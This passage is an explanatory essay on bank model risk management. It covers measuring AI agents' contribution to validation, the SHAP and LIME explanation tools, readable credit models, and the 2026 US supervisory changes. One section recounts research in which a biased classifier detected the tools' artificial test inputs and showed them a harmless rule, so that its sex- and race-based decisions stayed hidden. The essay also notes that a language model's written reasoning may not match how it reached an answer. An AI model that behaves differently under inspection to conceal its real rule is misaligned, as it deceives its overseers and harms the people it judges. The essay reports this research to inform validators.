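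Risk.net reports that conference speakers expected AI agents to automate model risk work from end to end and validators to move toward oversight and expert judgment. An AI agent is a program that can read files, use tools and draft findings. *Bot's job?*, also from Risk.net, reports that some quantitative analysts doubt AI can validate a bank's models, while supervisors have been cautiously welcoming.

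AI makes reports easy to produce, so their number and length are even weaker evidence of how carefully anyone examined a model. SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, so each bank has to work out for itself how to control an AI validator.

It is difficult to measure what an AI agent contributes to validation. A bank may digitize its records and automate its standard tests so that it can use an agent. If validation then improves, the agent can get credit for problems that the standard tests would have found without it. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the agent's effect from that of automation.

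The method compares three arrangements: the bank's current practice, a fixed workflow with digital records and mandatory automated tests but no AI, and the same workflow with one AI task added. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the automated tests did not report it. The agent may also save time by explaining faults that the tests did report, but the bank measures that benefit separately, in hours.

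To try out the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit-scoring model with five faults among them. One version has no faults, and another has only harmless changes. The automated tests detect three of the five faults. In one, the software uses the wrong weight, so an applicant who should score 536 scores 561 and passes the cutoff of 550. The tests miss the other two. One is a developer's claim that the model's forecasts are acceptable, although the model predicted 20 defaults in one segment and 45 borrowers defaulted. The other is a study of a district-based variable that omits the evidence on how the variable affects different groups.

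No AI agent took part. Instead, five scripted reviewers with fixed behavior examined the six versions.

| Scripted reviewer | Versions judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the automated tests | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the test results | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates every case | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
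| Reports harmless differences as defects | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | False alarms on 9 of 14 harmless differences |
| Accepts the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorsed all 3 false statements |

On the simpler measures in the second and third columns, the four flawed reviewers get identical scores and look moderately useful. The fourth column shows that none of them found anything new. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote both the reviewers and the scoring rules, so the experiment shows that the scoring can tell these behaviors apart, but not how well a real agent would perform.

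Ahmadi Achachlouei then added a check of defaults by segment to the automated tests, and this check caught the developer's false claim about the forecasts. The reviewer that repeats test results now judged five of the six versions correctly, although its behavior had not changed. A bank that looked only at that score would have thought its AI validator had improved.

A bank could test human validators the same way, by planting faults in a model without telling them and counting how many they find. That count would be a much better measure of the quality of their challenge than the date on a report, though still an imperfect one, because people can plant only the faults they think of.

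Ahmadi Achachlouei's own checks also passed when they should have failed. An early version of the evaluation passed all 41 checks, even though the program meant to compare two implementations of the model never ran the one under test. A later version passed all 62 checks but left missing answers out of the error rate. AI-assisted reviews found these and seven other defects. This is modest evidence that AI can help find flaws in a validation method, although Ahmadi Achachlouei led the reviews and nobody measured what the AI added.

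Testing a real agent properly would take many more cases. If an agent makes no serious error in 12 independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

and it would need 299 cases without an error to bring that limit down to 1%. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 12 groups of cases, in which two validators will score the outputs without knowing which arrangement produced them. It can show whether such a trial is workable, but not whether an agent is safe to rely on.

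An agent also has to save enough staff time to cover its cost. In the study's example, the agent costs $100,000 to set up and another $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the bank has to save about 67 hours per validation if it uses the agent for 10 validations, or 14 hours if it uses it for 50. The time people spend checking and correcting the agent's drafts counts against the saving, so a bank could break even by checking less.

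## 2018 to 2025: Explanation tools as evidence that an opaque model is sound

Machine-learning models made conceptual soundness much harder to review. Many older credit scores come from a logistic regression, an equation that gives each input a fixed weight. A validator can read the weights and check whether each one makes sense. For example, if late payments improve an applicant's score, something is probably wrong.

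A machine-learning algorithm finds patterns in hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one input can depend on the others. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview from the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. Such a model has no single weight for late payments. XGBoost, a popular method, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so a bank can print every tree and still not know how the model as a whole treats late payments.

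Banks therefore turned to explanation tools, which attribute a model's output to its inputs. The best known are SHAP and LIME. A validator who relies on them accepts something close to an interpretability claim, because the evidence is a tool's description of how the model works.

### How SHAP and LIME work

Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of default for a typical applicant and 30% for another. SHAP divides the 20-point difference among the model's three inputs, which are late payments, the share of the credit limit in use, and the length of the credit history. To calculate each share, SHAP replaces some of the second applicant's values with values from other applicants and records how the prediction changes.

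| Values taken from this applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Late payments | 18% |
| Credit use | 14% |
| Short history | 12% |
| Late payments and credit use | 28% |
| Late payments and short history | 20% |
| Credit use and short history | 16% |
| All three | 30% |

Late payments add 8 points if they enter before credit use, but 14 points if they enter after it. SHAP averages the contributions over all six possible orders, and late payments come before credit use in half of them:

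Late payments: (8 + 14) ÷ 2 = 11 points

Credit use: (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7 points

Short history: 2 points in every order

The contributions add up to 20 points. The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Three inputs require eight predictions, and each extra input doubles that number. A model with 652 inputs would require about 10¹⁹⁶ predictions, so the software estimates the contributions from a sample.

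LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple equation to the results. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the equation g that minimizes

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ is an altered copy of the real applicant, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalizes the use of many inputs. The weights in g are the explanation. A common version of SHAP solves the same kind of problem, with π and Ω chosen on game-theoretic grounds.

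### Why validators accepted the results

The output of both tools resembles the regression weights that validators already knew how to review. A validator can check that late payments raise the predicted risk, repeat the calculation for thousands of applicants and plot the results. FinRegLab found that some firms had included such plots in their reviews of conceptual soundness. These firms argued that a single input matters little in a model with thousands, so validators should look at the overall pattern.

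Lenders also had a legal reason to adopt explanation tools, because federal law requires them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any method they used for this. Bank regulators had not specified whether explanation tools were subject to model risk guidance, although SHAP seems to fit SR 11-7's definition of a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP and other measures of feature importance were the explanation methods financial firms in Britain used most, based on a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

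But a sensible-looking explanation can be accurate and still leave out what a validator needs to know. In the example above, late payments and credit use together raise the risk by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits those 6 points equally between the two inputs. A validator who sees only the contributions of 11, 7 and 2 points can't tell that the interaction exists, so they can't judge whether it is reasonable.

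### A biased model that the tools did not expose

Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately make the explanation wrong. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases that often look unlike real ones. For example, they might give a 19-year-old applicant a 20-year credit history, which is impossible.

The researchers used this difference to hide a biased model. In one experiment they took data on 1,000 German loan applicants and built a classifier that judged them solely by sex. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish real applicants from the artificial ones that the tools create. The combined model judged real applicants by sex and artificial ones by the size of their loan payments relative to income. The tools' explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule, because they rely heavily on artificial applicants.

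The researchers did the same with data on criminal defendants and on crime in US communities. In both cases, the hidden rule used race and the harmless rule used an invented, irrelevant input. The table shows how often the deception worked on cases held back from training, and how often the combined model still made the same decision as the biased one.

| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions as the biased model, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
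|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans (sex) | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |
| Criminal defendants (race) | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| US communities (race) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

SHAP was harder to fool. The model built to fool it didn't match the biased rule for a fifth of the German applicants, so it lost some of the bias it was meant to hide. When the harmless rule used two irrelevant inputs instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Changing several settings in the tools didn't expose the deception.

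A bank's validators would probably find this trick if they read the code, because it requires a second classifier with no legitimate purpose. The danger is greater when a vendor keeps its model secret, or when an outsider can only submit cases and see the results. Even then, the bias would be obvious if the outsider compared approval rates for real men and women, because the German model still judged most real applicants by sex.

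Explanations could also be wrong without any deception. Both tools depend on a model's outputs for impossible applicants, and those outputs may be largely accidental because developers fit models to real applicants. The experiment does not show how often such errors occur in practice. Researchers are still working on defenses. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, is about foiling the attack.

### Testing the tools on lending models

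*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested how well explanation tools work when nobody is trying to deceive them. The researchers used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012, and built four models to predict default within two years. The simplest was a logistic regression with 44 inputs, and the two most complex, an XGBoost model and a neural network, used 652. Seven technology companies took part, some with models of their own, and the researchers added free versions of SHAP and LIME.

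In one part of the study, each tool had to name the four inputs that contributed most to each of 3,000 applicants' rejections. Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four inputs. If those inputs explain the rejection, the model should reject most of the similar applicants too. In the second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They used four randomly chosen inputs as a baseline.

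The table gives average results for the complex models.

| Method | Similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | Rejected applicants accepted after the change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each input raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance. In 56% of comparisons, changing the inputs it named reduced the predicted risk more than changing random inputs did.

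SHAP did well only when users ranked its results in the right way. Some users ranked inputs by the size of their contribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk, so an input that had helped the applicant could appear as a reason for rejection. In the worst SHAP result, the model accepted 24% of similar applicants. Two of the three LIME results used the same ranking by size, but that doesn't fully explain LIME's poor performance, because the acceptance rate was at least 20% in all three, including the one that didn't rank by size.

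The gap was much smaller on the logistic regression. The model accepted 9% of similar applicants with the better SHAP ranking, 18% with LIME and 27% with random inputs, and in the other test LIME beat SHAP. A bank that tested its explanation tool on a model it could read might therefore conclude that LIME was adequate, and then use it on a complex model where it was not.

The tools that did well mostly named the same inputs, especially once the researchers grouped related ones, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Their answers had little in common with those of the tools that did badly. But Blattner and colleagues suggest that the weak tools tended to fail in similar ways. Agreement between two tools is therefore limited evidence that either is right, much like agreement between two VaR models that use the same historical data.

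Even the best explanations were incomplete. Changing the four inputs got at most 15% of rejected applicants accepted, because each input has only a small effect in a model with hundreds of them. The researchers warn that a short list of important inputs can fail to show how a model behaves in unusual situations, which is often what a validator most needs to know.

For model risk management, the study found that some tools could identify inputs that accounted for much of a model's overall behavior. The same tools could account for much of the change when the researchers applied the model to data from another period. No tool was best at every task. The companies' results are anonymous, so a bank can't use them to choose a vendor, but it can run similar tests itself.

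The test with similar applicants is especially useful because it uses only real people. It should also expose a model like the one Slack and colleagues built. If the tool attributes a rejection to the ratio of loan payments to income, the validator can look up other applicants with the same ratio. The model would accept many applicants of the other sex in that group, which would show that the explanation is wrong.

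These tests can rank explanation tools and reject bad ones, but they can't prove that the inputs a tool identifies are the most important. FinRegLab also reports that some people in the industry doubt a bank can establish conceptual soundness at all unless reviewers can document and understand every relationship in the model. Existing tools can't meet that standard, because they don't directly identify interactions between inputs in the most complex models.

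### Models built to be readable

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) argue in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* that banks can avoid the problem by using models that don't need a separate explanation. Both worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, though the views are their own. They regard SHAP and LIME as approximations with many pitfalls, and think opaque models are harder to defend to regulators.

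They propose limiting a model's structure during development. The model might use few inputs, or add up separate effects that a person can plot one at a time. Developers can require an effect to run in one direction, so that a better credit history never raises the predicted risk. One of their designs, GAMI-Net, combines a curve for each important input with a limited number of interactions between pairs of inputs, and a validator can look at each interaction directly.

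Sudjianto and Zhang also show how to turn a certain type of neural network into linear equations. Each unit in the network either outputs zero or follows a straight line, so the whole network reduces to one linear equation for any given borrower. Borrowers who activate the same units share the same equation. These equations describe the network exactly, whereas LIME only approximates a model near one applicant.

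Sudjianto and Zhang tried this on 16,000 mortgage records. A small network divided the borrowers into 62 groups, 14 of which contained a single record or only one outcome. They merged the groups until three remained, each with its own equation. For most borrowers, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value mattered most. For the riskiest group, the most important factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. A validator can compare each of these effects with what lenders know about default.

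They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The original network scored 0.832 on test data and the three equations scored 0.839, so simplification did not reduce accuracy in this case. But the original network had only ten hidden units, which made it easy to match. Half of the records in the sample were defaults, compared with less than 1% in the full data.

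The FinRegLab study gives a better idea of how much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model. Its logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and its XGBoost model 0.871. If each model had to pick the defaulter in each of 1,000 pairs of borrowers, XGBoost would get about 51 more right. This gap overstates the loss from readability, because the logistic regression also used far fewer inputs.

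The loss in performance appears smaller in the companies' own models. One company used only 20 inputs and a method designed to be easier to interpret, and another restricted the direction of most effects. Blattner and colleagues do not reveal which score belongs to which company, but the lowest of the six was 0.844, so neither company's model can have scored more than 0.027 below the best model. The study did not test whether a validator would have found either model readable.

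### Judging an opaque model by its results

Defenders of opaque models reply that a bank should care most about how well a model works. If an opaque model predicts default better than a readable one, banning it would lead to more bad loans and more wrongly rejected applicants. Validators can limit the danger by testing the model's results thoroughly and controlling its use.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an argument can work in engineering, using the example of a neural network that looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds. The paper defines model risk as an expected cost, calculated for each type of flaw by multiplying the probability of each model output by the cost of acting on it and adding up the results.

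The comparison covers three ways of inspecting welds. An inspector can check every image for £350 each, the model can work alone, or the inspector can check only the images in which the model reports a crack or another serious flaw. The combined approach is cheapest if most welds are sound. If porosity is the only flaw present, for example, more than 82.4% of the welds must have no flaw. The calculation requires the model's error rates but not an explanation of how the network reaches its results. It also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which favors human inspection.

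The weakness of this approach is that it needs a lot of test data when errors are rare and expensive. The network correctly identified all 60 test welds with the costliest flaw, but with a sample that small, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is still about 4.9%. On the study's assumptions, leaving such a flaw unrepaired costs about £97,500 on average, so a 4.9% miss rate would cost nearly £5,000 per flawed weld, far more than an inspection. Di Francesco and colleagues allow for this by treating the error rates as uncertain.

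Outcome tests are harder for lenders. In the FinRegLab data, outcomes took two years to appear, and about 45% of the people in the training data had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had rejected them. Lenders can't directly check a model's predictions about applicants who never got a card. Borrowers' behavior also changes with economic conditions, while a cracked weld looks much the same from year to year. Good past results are therefore weaker evidence for a credit model, and knowing why it makes its predictions is more useful.

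### What supervisors asked for

In its 2021 handbook, the OCC told examiners to check whether a bank considered explainability when it rated the risk of its AI models, as Sudjianto and Zhang report. The OCC defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions and how it reaches them. The handbook did not ban opaque models. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC called for a judgment on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use.

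Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, its statement on model risk at banks, in 2023. As Di Francesco and colleagues summarize them, its five principles cover much the same topics as SR 11-7, including a model inventory, independent validation and limits on use. They make the board accountable for the bank's models.

Under SS1/23, a lack of explainability makes a model count as more complex, which is one reason to examine it more intensively. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to treat a vendor's model as unfit for use if they do not fully understand it, whereas SR 11-7 let banks compensate for such gaps with more testing. The stricter rule would affect many firms if other countries adopted it. In the 2024 British survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

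Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, asked whether opaque models could meet existing rules. They reviewed guidance from five countries, including SR 11-7 and SS1/23. Most of the guidance did not mention explainability but implicitly required it, because managers had to understand models and validators had to assess their soundness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues concluded that deep neural networks would struggle to meet a strict reading of these rules. They considered explanation tools only a partial solution, because the results can be inaccurate, change sharply after small changes in the data, or be plausible but misleading.

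They also noticed that scaling scrutiny to risk makes banks apply the rules more intensively to some of the models least able to satisfy them, because opaque models used for important decisions get high risk ratings.

They propose letting a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people involved in its decisions and be ready to switch it off quickly. For models that determine regulatory capital, supervisors could limit the types of loans covered or set a stricter minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

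This is a reasonable compromise for a model whose errors soon become visible. It is riskier for a model that predicts rare losses, because the better performance that justifies the exception may come entirely from calm years. Supervisors would also have to judge how far a model falls short of the standard, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted way exists to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.

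Large language models make both problems worse. They have billions of parameters, can give different answers to the same question, and often come from companies that disclose little about how they trained them. They can also write out reasoning for an answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect how the model reached the answer. They suggest that the lack of explainability may limit banks to using language models for low-risk work.

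## 2025 to 2026: The guidance is replaced and generative AI is left out

In September 2025, the White House's science and technology office asked for comments on federal rules that were holding back AI. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, replied that outdated supervision was delaying tools for detecting fraud and cyberattacks, and asked for "modernization of legacy model risk frameworks", according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Another trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), warned that unclear regulation was creating barriers.

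The banks got their modernization on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued SR 26-2. In its cover letter to *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve cited 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. Banks got much less clarity about AI, because the new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which uses software tools to carry out tasks.

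### The two texts compared

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only "complex" methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Which banks | All sizes, with less expected of small ones (the FDIC normally exempted those under $1 billion) | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
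| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Use before validation | Temporary, with a deadline and limits | Possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls; no deadline |
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
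| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The tone also changed. SR 11-7 told banks what they "should" do, whereas SR 26-2 mostly describes what "sound practice" involves or what banks "generally" do.

The narrower definition settles some old arguments about anti-money-laundering software. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a set value no longer counts as a model. But the definition may also exclude tools that can cause serious harm. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, gives the example of k-means clustering, which sorts customers into groups so that each customer is close to the average of their group. Banks often use it to decide which customers to treat alike, but it is a rule of thumb with no economic theory behind it. The consultancy advises risk managers to keep monitoring such tools anyway.

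Spreadsheets are another doubtful case. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory. But if a spreadsheet only prepares data for such a model, a bank could now classify it as simple arithmetic, even though a wrong formula in it can do just as much harm.

SR 26-2 also asks banks to rank models by materiality, which depends on how much business relies on a model and what the model is for. A bank may only need to list a model it considers immaterial and watch for changes that would make the model matter more. This is a sensible way to keep validators from spending as long on trivial models as on critical ones. Banks do the ranking themselves, but the agencies wrote that models for managing financial risk are generally riskier than others. JPMorgan's VaR model and Silicon Valley Bank's deposit model would both have been hard to classify as immaterial.

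The missing deadline is a greater concern. The agencies still want banks to validate a model before first use in most cases, and to tell users about its limits if they can't. But JPMorgan's CIO could easily have described its wish to get back under a VaR limit by the end of January 2012 as an urgent business need. JPMorgan's failure to set a deadline at least violated SR 11-7.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scores, which had called for "an understandable relationship" between creditworthiness and any variable that disadvantaged a protected group. Fair-lending law still applies, but SR 26-2 does not call for a comparable explanation.

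### Effective challenge without a fixed structure

The new guidance keeps much of SR 11-7. Banks are still expected to assess conceptual soundness, monitor models in use, compare outputs with real outcomes, validate vendors' models, and consider whether several models could fail together. Effective challenge remains the central idea, and the people who provide it still need enough influence to get a model changed.

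In the new guidance, the agencies replaced incentives with independence in their list of what effective challenge requires. In 2011 they had treated independence as a way to get incentives right. They now mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest, but no longer suggest tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is close to their 2011 view that banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes. JPMorgan's experience supports this view, because its Model Review Group belonged to the risk division, separate from the traders, and still approved a model with known faults. A bank that spends less on separate departments and more on skilled reviewers could get better validation.

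A bank could use the sentence to justify moving its validators into the business that profits from the models. An outsider can check an organization chart in minutes, but has to read the reviews closely to judge their rigor. SR 11-7 offered some help by pointing to a record of models that the bank had changed or restricted because of a validation, but SR 26-2 doesn't name any such evidence. Charles River Associates expects internal auditors to look more closely at whether effective challenge is credible, which would help if the auditors know enough about modeling.

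### "Interpretability measures" as evidence

SR 26-2 gives banks a new way to assess conceptual soundness. For some models, the agencies wrote, a bank may find it more practical to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others than to review its theory.

This is a mild official endorsement of what many validators were already doing with SHAP. There is little theory to review in an XGBoost model with 652 inputs, so a validator has to learn about it some other way. But an assessment can be "practical" to carry out and still give incorrect results.

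The agencies did not define an interpretability measure or set a test for one. Suppose two banks validate the same complex credit model. The first uses LIME, which in FinRegLab's study did little better than naming inputs at random. The second uses SHAP and checks its explanations against how the model treats real applicants with similar values. Both banks can report that they assessed conceptual soundness with an interpretability measure, and SR 26-2 gives an examiner no specific reason to prefer the second report.

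A strict validator could still object to an explanation from an untested tool, because the agencies ask for critical analysis of the quality of the evidence and such an explanation is poor evidence. The tool might also count as a model, and then the bank should validate it too. But the bank has to work this out on its own.

Benchmarking has a similar problem. In 2011 the agencies warned that agreement with a benchmark could give false comfort. They did not repeat the warning in 2026, although they now present benchmarking as a possible alternative to reviewing a model's theory.

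### What examiners can still enforce

The agencies wrote that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote cites the 2021 rules, which had already stopped examiners from criticizing a "violation" of guidance. According to the footnote, supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

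The OCC also withdrew its handbook, which had told its examiners what to look for in a validation report. Then, in August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC raised the threshold for supervisory findings. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that the regulators wanted examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation.

Suppose an examiner discovers that a bank prices $5 billion of loans with a model nobody has validated. In 2015 the examiner could cite SR 11-7, issue a finding with a deadline, and escalate if the bank did nothing. After the 2021 rules, the examiner had to explain how the missing validation could hurt the bank. Since 2 November 2026, unless the bank has broken the law, an OCC or FDIC examiner has also had to show that the harm can reasonably be expected. An examiner who can't show this can only make a non-binding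 observation.

This standard works especially poorly for unvalidated models. Validation is how a bank finds out whether a model is likely to cause harm, so an examiner may need the results of a validation to justify demanding one. Examiners can sometimes use other evidence, such as a run of bad forecasts, but by then the model may already have cost the bank money.

The capital rules and anti-money-laundering law still bind banks where they apply. For other models, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) concluded that regulators will intervene in fewer situations under the new guidance.

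The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks have not gained much freedom. It notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules, even though the agencies called it guidance. The article predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge AI. They probably will, but they now have less power when a bank gives a poor answer.

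### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The agencies explained in a footnote that they left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools that SR 26-2 doesn't cover.

Ten days later, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller explanation in remarks published as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). Bowman said that supervisors had stretched SR 11-7 "beyond its original purpose" over the years. Bowman wanted SR 26-2 to apply narrowly to traditional models and basic AI, and expected banks to control generative AI through their other risk management. The Federal Reserve was also simplifying its vendor guidance, which Bowman considered vague.

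There are also technical reasons for a separate approach. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a Risk.net article, explains that model validation assumes a model always gives the same output for the same inputs. A language model can answer the same question differently each time.

This obstacle is smaller than it looks because a validator can ask the same question many times. If a model answers a question wrongly 2% of the time, ten attempts will all be correct about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so a short test will usually miss the problem. With 300 attempts, the chance of seeing no error is about 0.2%. Running a few hundred attempts takes little effort, but someone still has to be able to recognize a wrong answer.

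Changes to the model and its uses are harder to deal with. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, says SR 11-7's methods are built around periodic review, stable models and clearly limited uses, whereas an AI agent's behavior may change materially between validations. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), calls full validation before deployment "nearly impossible" because vendors update their models continuously and bank staff find uses that the developers never anticipated.

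In principle, SR 11-7 covered models that change, because it asked banks to validate material changes and examine new uses. But if a vendor updates a model every month and a validation takes three months, the validators will always be reporting on an old version. Better monitoring can partly compensate for this, but a bank should still run the tests it can before deployment, since they may reveal serious faults.

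The same article argues that slow validation may also make a bank less safe if it keeps the bank from using AI to defend itself. AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software vulnerabilities very quickly, and criminals don't wait for validation before using such tools. This is a good argument for speed in cybersecurity but a weak one in lending, where a bank can usually keep using its existing model for a few more months.

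The exclusion is odd because the guidance covers a regression that estimates the risk of a small-business loan but mentions only in a footnote an AI agent that can approve the same loan. But if a language model summarizes a borrower's accounts and the bank feeds the summary into a default model, the default model's validators still have to check the quality of that input. The second American Banker article reports that auditors already trace data from generative AI tools through credit models and into banks' loan-loss reserves.

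SR 26-2 might apply to interpretability tools but not to the generative models they examine. A probe for detecting deception in a language model, for example, is an ordinary classifier and doesn't generate anything, so the guidance might cover it if a bank relied on it.

### What fills the gap

In April 2026 the OCC wrote that the agencies planned "in the near future" to request information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By early December they did not appear to have published the request. Without it, the agencies have no public comments on which to base the more specific guidance that both banks and critics want.

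The OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun asking banks to map their use of AI in riskier areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to The Daily Record (2026). They also asked about vendors, client data and "kill switches" that shut a system down. According to Tolomia (2026), examiners raised AI in every routine examination, but mainly to gather facts, since the agencies had not required any specific practices. Both accounts rely on three unnamed people, probably the same three. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

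### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, with a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order issued that autumn, uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies previously called artificial intelligence and their potential, which includes an ordinary customer service chatbot. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

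The framework has 16 components, from data governance to cybersecurity, and is mainly meant for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Such an agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2, because it follows fixed rules. The OCC's approach is better here, since a bank can lose money through a simple program as easily as through a complex one.

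The OCC suggests that "more independent validation", less autonomy and more direct human oversight may be appropriate for high-consequence uses. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, what data it can access and what actions it can take before deploying it. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work based on factors such as the possible consequences, how quickly the system changes and whether a vendor keeps updating it.

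With this flexibility, a bank could respond to a vendor's frequent updates by testing more often or by arguing that the updates make independent validation infeasible.

How thorough, frequent and independent testing should be may likewise depend on how material the use is. Under the framework, banks may monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance, which is important for systems that act at scale. An agent that handles 100,000 payments a day and gets 99.99% of them right still makes ten errors daily. The framework covers independent challenge and internal audit in the same component, whereas SR 11-7 kept the two jobs separate.

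None of this creates obligations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks it still gives banks an idea of what examiners will consider, so cautious banks will probably prepare accordingly.

Examiners' questions can be useful even when no rule requires a bank to act on them. In early 2012, no OCC examiner seems to have asked why JPMorgan's new VaR model would cut its measured risk so much. A framework that prompts examiners to ask about testing and independence would make them less likely to miss such questions. But if a bank answers that nobody independent has tested its AI agent, the examiner can't cite the framework to require independent testing.

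### The state examiners' guide

State regulators published a guide for examiners seven weeks before the OCC did. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella group produced the guide, which contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that it covers generative AI. The guide also applies to financial technology companies, which may not have a federal bank examiner.

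The 79% is a share of banks by number, not by assets. The OCC supervises JPMorgan's main bank, for example. But the guide reaches many small banks below SR 26-2's $30 billion threshold, and these banks are likely to buy their AI from vendors instead of building it.

By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Examiners' first question may be where the bank uses AI, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). Some banks may find this hard to answer, because employees can use unapproved AI tools and vendors can add AI to software the bank already has. Examiners need a list of AI systems before they can scrutinize them further, but as with the model inventories under SR 11-7, they can check that the list is complete without learning whether anyone tested the systems on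 it.

### Did the agencies go too far?

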